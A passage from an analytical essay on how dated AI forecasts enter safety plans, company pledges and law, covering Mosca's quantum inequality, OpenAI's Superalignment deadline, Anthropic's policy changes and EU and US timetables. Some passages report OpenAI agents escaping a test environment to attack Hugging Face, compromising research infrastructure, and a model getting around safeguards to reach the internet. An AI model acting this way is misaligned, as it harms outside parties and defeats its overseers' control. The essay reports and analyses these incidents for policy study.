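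Spending quickly can still be right. If the foundation thinks its money would do five times as much good before 2029 as afterward, it should spend most of it early, because 28% × 5 is larger than 72% × 1. But it can't make that comparison if it has already ruled out one of the two cases.

### Planning for a quantum computer with no known date

Cryptographers have dealt with a similar problem for years. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key cryptography that protects much of the internet, and nobody knows when someone will build one. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organizations would have to replace their cryptography before then, and sooner still if they had secrets to keep for a long time. Mosca's inequality is a simple test of whether they have left it too late:

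*x* + *y* > *z*

Here *x* is how many years the information has to stay secret, *y* is how many years it takes to switch to new cryptography, and *z* is how many years remain until the quantum computer exists. If *x* + *y* is larger than *z*, some secrets will come out too early. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once the quantum computer exists, so the last message sent under the old system, *y* years from now, still needs *x* years of protection.

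The inequality also works with a range of probabilities for *z* instead of a known value. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts, whose answers implied a 28 to 49% chance of such a machine within 10 years and a 51 to 70% chance within 15. If a hospital needs eight years to switch and its records have to stay secret for seven more, *x* + *y* is 15, so there is at least an even chance that the last messages it sends before switching will become readable too early. To bring that risk well below 28%, the hospital would need to cut *x* + *y* to well under ten years, and *y* is usually the only part it can change.

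The survey is not very solid. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, notes that the number of experts fell from 37 in 2023 to 26, that none was based in China, and that one answer option covered everything from 30 to 70%. The upper ten-year estimate rose from 34% to 49% in one year, and with so few respondents it is hard to tell how much of that was noise. Several major results also came out after the survey closed. Ivezic, whose consulting firm advises on quantum threats, would rather track measurable engineering progress, but also thinks the choice between 28% and 49% makes no practical difference because either is far more than an organization should accept.

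Governments and companies have set deadlines without settling the question. American standards officials had planned to discourage the old algorithms from 2030 and disallow them in 2035, according to *Google Just Drew a Line in the Sand* (2026). In March 2026 Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* set a target of 2029 for its own switch, citing progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates of how large a machine the attack would need. The order President Trump signed in June, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires federal agencies to protect their most important systems by the end of 2030 for key establishment, which is how two computers agree on a secret key, and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures. Putting key establishment first fits Mosca's inequality. Adversaries can record an exchange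 of keys now and break it later, but they can't forge a signature until they have the machine, so *x* is zero for most signatures.

The deadlines have at least produced instructions and guidance. Agencies had 30 days to name someone to lead the switch to quantum-proof encryption. Three days after the signing, Kelley (2026) reported in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* that the White House budget office had told agencies to work in phases and submit plans. By October the standards agency NIST had published guidance on which systems to protect first, according to Coker (2026) in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026), an executive at the security company QuSecure called 2030 a "tangible compliance deadline" and said that agencies without an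 inventory of their cryptography were already behind. It is unclear whether agencies will finish on time, especially as the order depends on Congress providing the money.

Bringing a deadline forward also has drawbacks. In *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) describes drafting an article that recommended replacing key exchange immediately but taking time to redesign other systems around the new signatures, which are much larger. Valsorda abandoned that advice when the finishing date moved from 2035 to 2029. Engineers will now have to fit large signatures into places designed for small ones. Valsorda would also drop most plans to combine old and new signatures, even though combining them would protect users if someone found a flaw in the new method. Some security hardware with built-in keys may not be replaced in time.

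Valsorda accepts these losses because users want more than "better-than-even odds" of being secure. Valsorda would decide the same way even if the most likely outcome were that nobody builds the machine in our lifetimes. The readiness rule gives the same result when being late would do great harm, because the planner then uses an early percentile instead of the mode.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Cryptographers already have replacements that they trust, so *y* is mostly engineering time, and the survey could use a precise event, breaking a standard 2048-bit key within 24 hours. Nobody has a finished method for aligning an AI much smarter than people, so *y* is unknown for the most important safeguard. People may also never agree on when loss of control has happened. The approach works better for safeguards that engineers and officials already know how to build, such as secure data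 centers or an incident-reporting system.

### Which kind of forecast each task needs

| Task | What the planner needs |
|---|---|
| Budgets, contracts and shared deadlines | A year, chosen by the planner |
| Finishing a safeguard that is slow to build | An early percentile |
| Dividing money among projects | The whole forecast, with leverage |
| Pausing training or restricting a model | A capability trigger |
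| Paying support to displaced workers | A trigger based on job losses |
| Building government expertise | No date, since it is useful in any case |

The year in the top row is a deadline, like the end of 2030 in the quantum order. Hundreds of offices and suppliers can work to it without agreeing on when the threat will arrive. A planner can derive it from an early percentile of the forecast, announce it without claiming that anything will happen then, and keep it when the forecast moves by a few months. If agencies miss it, everyone can see which ones were late.

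Triggers suit measures that would do harm if they came too early. Sarma and colleagues would base security rules on what AI has been shown to do, and help for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. But they add that unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work to set up. The system for making payments therefore needs a finishing date based on an early percentile, even if the payments themselves wait for a trigger. A trigger can also show that a date needs revising. One of their examples is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, at which point planners should revisit any plan that assumes a late arrival.

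A single safeguard may need a forecast, a deadline and a capability threshold. Suppose a company wants to protect its model weights from a hostile government, and its forecast gives a 10% chance that the first model worth stealing will exist by the end of 2028. The company might make that date its deadline for the protection and put it into its hiring plan and data center contracts. It would also commit not to train beyond a set level of ability until the protection works. If a model reaches that level in 2027, the company has to pause even though its schedule had another year to run. If none has reached it by 2031, the company has paid for two or three years of security that it didn't strictly need.

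## How AI companies have used dates

When an AI company names a year for an event, it usually has some power over that event. Kokotajlo and Ord can predict when AI will take over AI research, but OpenAI can bring that date forward, delay it or abandon the project. A company's date is therefore partly a statement of intent, and it matters who will be held responsible if a promised safeguard never appears or the event does harm.

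### OpenAI's four-year deadline for alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. The plan was to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a huge scale to align more capable systems. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years.

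The company admitted that it might fail. It would count the effort as a success only if the team convinced other researchers in machine learning and AI safety that it had solved the problem.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team did publish experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

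One of Kahn's sources also said that nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule. Because the deadline was four years away and no amounts were due before then, it was hard to show that the company had broken its promise. If OpenAI had promised a stated number of chips at each quarterly review of its computing budgets, staff could have pointed to a shortfall within months.

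The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, the promised amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later.

OpenAI's 2023 goal is due in mid-2027, about seven months from now, and the company will probably miss it. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The same day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer (quoted in Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI disbanded the team behind the goal long ago, and both of the team's leaders have left, so it isn't clear who would have to explain the failure.

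### The research intern and the automated researcher

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI's goal was to have an "automated AI research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", but thought being open about it was in the public interest, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

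OpenAI met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still needed a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for this, but OpenAI chose the definition, took the measurements and used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. It did not have to convince anyone outside the company, as the Superalignment team would have had to, so the target is a weaker way of holding OpenAI to account.

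OpenAI has kept the date of its second target but changed what it expects to happen by then. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems working with people might be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* took this as a retreat from full automation and said it was unclear whether the reasons were technical or social.

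OpenAI may not have retreated much. The June post still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals, and in September OpenAI again gave March 2028 as the date for creating one, under human supervision. If "a significant fraction" is read loosely, OpenAI may have reached it already. By mid-August its agents were doing about three workdays of work for every one done by humans, although hours worked are a poor measure of how much research the agents do.

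The September 2026 target seems to have had one useful effect. That month, OpenAI published figures on how much its researchers spend on agents, how many experiments they run and how often they have to intervene. Kahn called the picture unusually granular. OpenAI gave other reasons for publishing the figures, including its view that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improvement, so it might have published them without a deadline.

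It is harder to tell whether the date sped up the research, because Anthropic was automating its own research at the same time, and competition alone might have sped it up.

### Kaplan's choice for humanity

In a December 2025 interview with the Guardian, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that humanity would have to decide, between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He was not promising that his company would do something by a certain month.

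This can be read as an honest call for a public choice. If self-training AI goes badly, the harm will reach people who have never heard of Anthropic, and a scientist who expects such a choice within a few years should probably tell them. One company also can't make the choice for its rivals. Anthropic's later statements fit this reading. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that "people outside AI companies should be involved in this deliberation" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

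The less generous reading is that "humanity" is a misleading name for the people who will decide. A few executives, some of whom work with Kaplan, approve training runs, and humanity has no procedure for doing so. The real process is also likely to be more gradual than a single decision between 2027 and 2030. Nolan reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Nobody outside the company had voted on that. If Anthropic keeps handing over a little more of the work, it could reach full automation without anyone ever asking the public.

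Both readings seem partly right, and the important issue is what happens if no government has decided anything by 2030. Companies that are free to continue will presumably do so. The call for a public choice would be more convincing if Anthropic promised not to let its models train their successors without human supervision until a named body had approved it. A failure to decide would then mean waiting, rather than leaving the choice to the companies.

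### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, relied on capability triggers instead of dates and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, less than three months after the interview, dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but turned some of the stricter ones planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry.

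Anthropic (2026) said the triggers had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The company also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements by itself, and quoted a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

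Competition was the other main reason. Kaplan said at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors continued, according to Nolan. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in. The argument has some merit, since a careful company that falls far behind loses much of its influence. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them is responsible for the pace.

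In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that competition is a real problem. They were rather negative about the change at first, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and they expect that other companies may now weaken their own promises. Closer study made them more positive, particularly because the new policy requires Anthropic to publish more about its safety goals and risks. Losing the promise to pause worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and partly because a footnote in the old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. On balance, they think it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow.

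That is a better defense of the new policy than of the old one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". For more than two years, many people outside the company thought it had made a firmer promise than it had, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct them.

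The revision also changed the trigger for automated research. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached it, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic had therefore required extra safeguards at a capability level close to, though somewhat above, the research intern that OpenAI had set a deadline for building.

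Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one, and Anthropic no longer promised to make the case for safety. Lifland and colleagues read METR's autumn findings as showing that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. That is not far below the doubling in version 3.0, although the two figures may use different baselines. The threshold may have changed again, because Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

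Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a list of safety goals that it doesn't regard as binding and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The goals have some of the weaknesses of the Superalignment pledge, since the company sets them and grades its own progress. The reports are better in one respect, because people outside the company don't have to wait four years to find out that something has gone wrong.

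### Using the warnings against the companies

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation post warned of extinction by the end of the decade and attributed that warning to the people building AI. Because Coxon had worked with them, the post was closer to an accusation than to another forecast from an outside critic, since people who believe this warning and keep building need a good reason. According to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter, Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

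Public attention to AI risk rose sharply after the resignation. The same month, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The resignation may not have prompted his call, since both companies already had plenty of other reasons to worry. Over the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Even if Coxon did influence what followed, the phrase "by the end of the decade" may have contributed very little, because an insider's resignation over the risk of human extinction would have been news without a date.

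On 12 November several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it hard for the companies to claim they didn't know about the danger. But a warning isn't an admission of breaking the law, and many leaders also argued that careful developers could make the risk small. The case is less than a month old, and nobody knows how much weight a court will give the warnings.

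Naming a year could matter more in an ordinary negligence case, where the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. A company that had publicly predicted a dangerous capability for 2028 could not easily claim surprise after an accident in 2029. Amodei, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has likewise said that AI labs must own their risks.

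If dated warnings can be used as evidence against a company in court, its lawyers will advise staff not to publish any, and the public will lose some of the best-informed forecasts available. Courts and lawmakers could avoid this by judging a company on what it knew and did, whether or not it told anyone. Internal forecasts would then count as much as public ones, so a company could not protect itself by staying silent.

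### Limits without a date

In November 2026, the companies argued publicly about whether humans or AI should make decisions. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this view as a consensus among some staff, and as hotly contested. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both said people should stay in charge. Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he said should stay subject to democratic processes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car.

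Training the next AI fits neither category very well. A company can delegate it like any other task, yet the result could determine whether people can still govern later. The dispute was therefore partly about Kaplan's choice, though nobody seems to have attached a year to it this time. Like "humanity will have to decide", the phrase "humanity will hand over authority" leaves out the company that would hand it over.

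Since then the heads of both companies have asked for limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement could start without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". He wants limits on "how fast and how far" it may go, and thinks governments will have to limit how much more intelligent than people AI can become (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He said he found this hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He did not name a deadline and said he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029.

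OpenAI has set a date of March 2028 for an automated researcher but no date for the limits its chief executive thinks such research will need. If those limits depend on new laws, an agreed way of measuring intelligence and cooperation from rivals, there is little time to put them in place. OpenAI could address this itself by saying it will not go beyond a stated level of automation until the limits exist, even if it misses its date. It has said it will slow down or stop if it finds the safety risk unacceptable, but that leaves the judgment to OpenAI.

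Anthropic's position on a pause has a similar gap. In June it backed a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, describes this as a call to prepare for a coordinated slowdown with a capability trigger: models beginning to build their own successors. By late November Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. A week later Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China.

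These statements are compatible, but together they support a pause only on a condition that Amodei doesn't expect anyone to meet. Some observers were already suspicious in June because Anthropic had filed to go public the week before. Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic, by staying near the front of AI development in the hope of improving other companies' safety practices, also encourages them to race toward superintelligence.

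### What slowed the companies down in 2026

Both companies slowed some of their work in 2026, for reasons that, by their own accounts, had little to do with any named year. After discovering on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it found early signs in a capability test that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz.

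The August restrictions also show that a slowdown of this kind may do little to reduce total research. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of that drop, so by these figures total use fell by only around 2%. This is reasonable if the aim was to contain one dangerous model, but it would give alignment research little extra time to catch up.

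Forecasts are more likely to have influenced Anthropic's November decision, since Lotz reports that it did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one. The company put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In his essay, Amodei argues for slowing down because AI is overtaking human abilities so quickly. He may well have had a year in mind, and METR had just reported how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up, but the speed would have been a reason to slow down whether he expected full automation in 2027 or 2029.

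Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, which is an alternative to naming a date. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times reports that the wait could become longer. If the company trained such a model every four months, 14 days would be about 12% of the time between models. If it trained one every month, the wait would be nearly half. The rule would therefore slow research more as the pace increased, without anyone having to predict when that would happen. For now the effect is probably small, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

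## How dated forecasts have entered laws and regulatory timetables

Lawmakers set dates for when a rule takes effect or a company must hire an auditor. In four cases since 2025, someone openly used a dated AI forecast to argue for a government policy. But for most of the laws and deadlines now in place, there is no evidence that a forecast influenced the date, and officials and companies usually gave other reasons.

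### A budget speech and its sources

The most prominent official to adopt such a forecast is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. She used it on 20 May 2025 to argue for a more flexible EU budget, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). The EU plans its spending seven years ahead and commits 90% of it at the start. When governments negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Her next example of the need for flexibility was storms, floods and heatwaves.

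Her argument for flexibility holds even if the forecast is wrong, because Commission expectations that moved by 24 years between one budget and the next could easily move again. But she presented "next year" as what the Commission expected, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked to see the evidence.

The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts. One was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal. The others were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose companies all benefit when people expect AI to advance quickly.

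MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported that 73 scientists published a letter on 10 November 2025 asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. More than 200 academics had signed it within days. The letter, quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), dismisses the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". It omits Bengio from its account of her sources, which makes them look somewhat worse than they were. According to Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, the signatories also worried about whether the Commission could regulate companies whose claims it repeated.

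A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson told RTÉ that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios" (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That policy is sensible and close to what Sarma and colleagues recommend, but it is hard to reconcile with the statement "we expect this to happen already next year".

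The 2050 figure was less outdated than she implied. In late 2023, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts still gave even odds of machines beating people at every task by 2047. That is a much higher bar than "approaching human reasoning", so she may have been comparing dates for two different things. Her vaguer claim has held up better than the letter's signatories expected. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Anthropic's Claude Fable might beat the best humans at some kinds of task, though definitely not at everything. Even if the Commission was right about 2026, it could still have had poor evidence for that forecast in 2025.

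Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that such speculation has already shaped policy. They cite the Commission's expectation, in its AI Continent plan, that the next models will bring a leap towards AGI, and an in-house chatbot project costing about €7 million over three years. The plan came out in April 2025, before the speech, and the project relies on cloud contracts from 2020 to 2024. These examples show that the Commission was enthusiastic about AI, but not that the date changed what it bought.

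### Forecasts put to American officials

In March 2025, as the White House was preparing an AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) sent it a list of requests and a forecast that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The company defined this as AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. In its public announcement, Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It also wrote in the submission that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. A planner would treat these claims differently, since the first gives an earliest date, the second predicts a narrow period, and the third gives a latest date and expresses no doubt.

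Some of Anthropic's requests were about safety. It asked the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, build teams to test models for national security threats, and write security standards for AI data centers. Other requests would help American companies build powerful AI sooner. The company projected that training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and asked for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts by then. Of the six policy areas in the announcement, only energy had a target year, so the safety requests had no deadline.

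Anthropic later wrote that many of the White House plan's recommendations reflected its submission. The company praised the plan's support for infrastructure and safety testing but was still asking for strict export controls and transparency standards. The overlap between the plan and the submission doesn't show that the forecast persuaded anyone, especially on energy, which the administration had already made a priority.

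Three months later, Amodei used a dated forecast to oppose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that Congress was considering. He wrote in the New York Times that AI could fundamentally change the world "within two years; in 10 years, all bets are off". The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he feared a ban would leave states unable to act and the country without a national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard, which could eventually replace similar state laws.

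This is the best use of a date among the four cases, because the conclusion that a ten-year ban was too long holds for a wide range of forecasts. The ban would have lasted until 2035. Toby Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Someone with his forecast could reject the "within two years" forecast and still agree that the ban was too long.

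The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025, but Amodei's forecast was probably not decisive. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes it alongside nine other objections, none of which names a year for a future AI development. Most are about harms AI was already causing or the states' right to protect their residents.

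In his Senate testimony of September 2026, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and was the only one of the four to state a probability. He asked for much more transparency. OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one of several incidents involving groups of rogue AI agents, and had given it six days on the premises. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from AI research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for that research, and suggested 10% as an example.

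By a rough calculation, the second request might move the date with even odds from the end of 2028 to the summer of 2031. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a tenth of the computing power might make research about three times slower. By that rule, a fifth of the computing power would make it 3^(log₁₀ 5), or about 2.2, times slower. Multiplying the 27 months between his testimony and the end of 2028 by that factor gives the 2031 date. This leaves out the chips that companies will add in the meantime, and a cut that began later would cause a shorter delay.

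Neither request depends on 2028 being right. Kokotajlo also offered a test that doesn't involve a year. He said that if companies really slow down, the trend lines of their progress towards automated research will bend downward.

### A plan to reach 2040

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has also used a date as a goal. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

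Only the 2030 date is a forecast. It was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, while Kokotajlo considers it a little late. He told Lawfare that the group is uncertain about timing and wants its scenarios to use different default years. This partly addresses the complaint that *AI 2027* drew too much attention to one year, although readers who see only the new title may remember 2040.

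The delay would start with chips. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could control the supply of new ones. They would trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centers, which are hard to hide. The group estimates the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. All these chips would go into licensed data centers, where each country could inspect what the other was doing. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

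Companies could keep training models in these data centers, but only up to a capability limit that both countries would raise together. They would have to disclose "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders could check their work. In the mid-2030s they would pause with AIs roughly at the level of the best human experts and use them, inside secure data centers, to work on alignment. The year 2040 is a guess at when this work might be finished. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure superintelligence is safe.

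Before that stage, too long a delay would also be dangerous. Arms control agreements often collapse, and a country that had hidden the other 1.5% of chips might be able to build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually make such an AI possible on much smaller machines, which inspectors would struggle to find.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that countries would build up enormous computing power during the delay, so a race would be far faster if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo guesses that a hundred times as much computing power would make research about ten times faster. If the step from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year, it would then take about five weeks. The plan addresses this by making sure governments can destroy the new data centers if the deal fails, which would return everyone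 to roughly the computing power they started with. That would reduce the danger only if governments actually destroyed some of the most valuable buildings in the world during a crisis.

Others doubt the politics or the economics. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside self-interest. Kokotajlo told Axios that the group should still recommend the best policy, even though policymakers will probably ignore it. He has since become more hopeful, because about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) finds the economic premise so implausible that he is inclined to dismiss the whole scenario. The plan forecasts triple-digit annual growth in some years. The case for delay doesn't depend on that growth,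 though the promise of great wealth is part of the plan's political appeal.

The schedule is a problem even for people who like the plan. In the scenario, the deal with China comes only after the president elected in November 2028 takes office in January 2029. By Kokotajlo's September forecast, there is about an even chance that companies will have automated AI research by then. He told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal, because serious regulation at home would probably be easier to pass and could make a deal more likely. The monitoring technology also needs to be ready before anyone signs, so work on it can't wait for the election.

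### Deadlines with other explanations

Timing matters in the following rules and proposals too, but nobody has shown that a forecast determined their dates.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The short deadlines suggest urgency, but the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents, rather than a dated forecast, could explain it. Kokotajlo's testimony can't have prompted the accord, because he gave it the day after the signing. Companies also have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is awkward.

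Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write rules, so the delay is weak evidence of when the drafters expect dangerous AI.

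Some states have moved faster. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California has required published frameworks since January 2026 and allows 15 days for incident reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a similar Illinois law also starts in 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

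The EU has postponed some deadlines in its AI Act, which sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main stated reason was that the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Opponents of a delay had argued in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that industry was mainly responsible for holding up those standards.

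Six months after von der Leyen told the budget conference to expect AI near human reasoning in 2026, her Commission proposed postponing rules that were due to start that year. This is fairly good evidence that her forecast didn't drive the timetable.

### Which rules would be working in time

The table puts the official dates beside the forecasts and targets.

| Date | Rule or official deadline | Forecast or target |
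|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | – |
| August 2026 | EU gains power to evaluate and restrict general-purpose models | – |
| End of 2026 | Six companies to have safety teams and outside auditors | Start of the period Anthropic named in 2025 for powerful AI |
| January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's laws take effect; minimum standards due under the accord | – |
| June 2027 | – | End of Amodei's "two years" |
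| December 2027 | EU duties for most high-risk systems | Clark: 30% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of the year |
| During 2028 | Illinois's audits begin | – |
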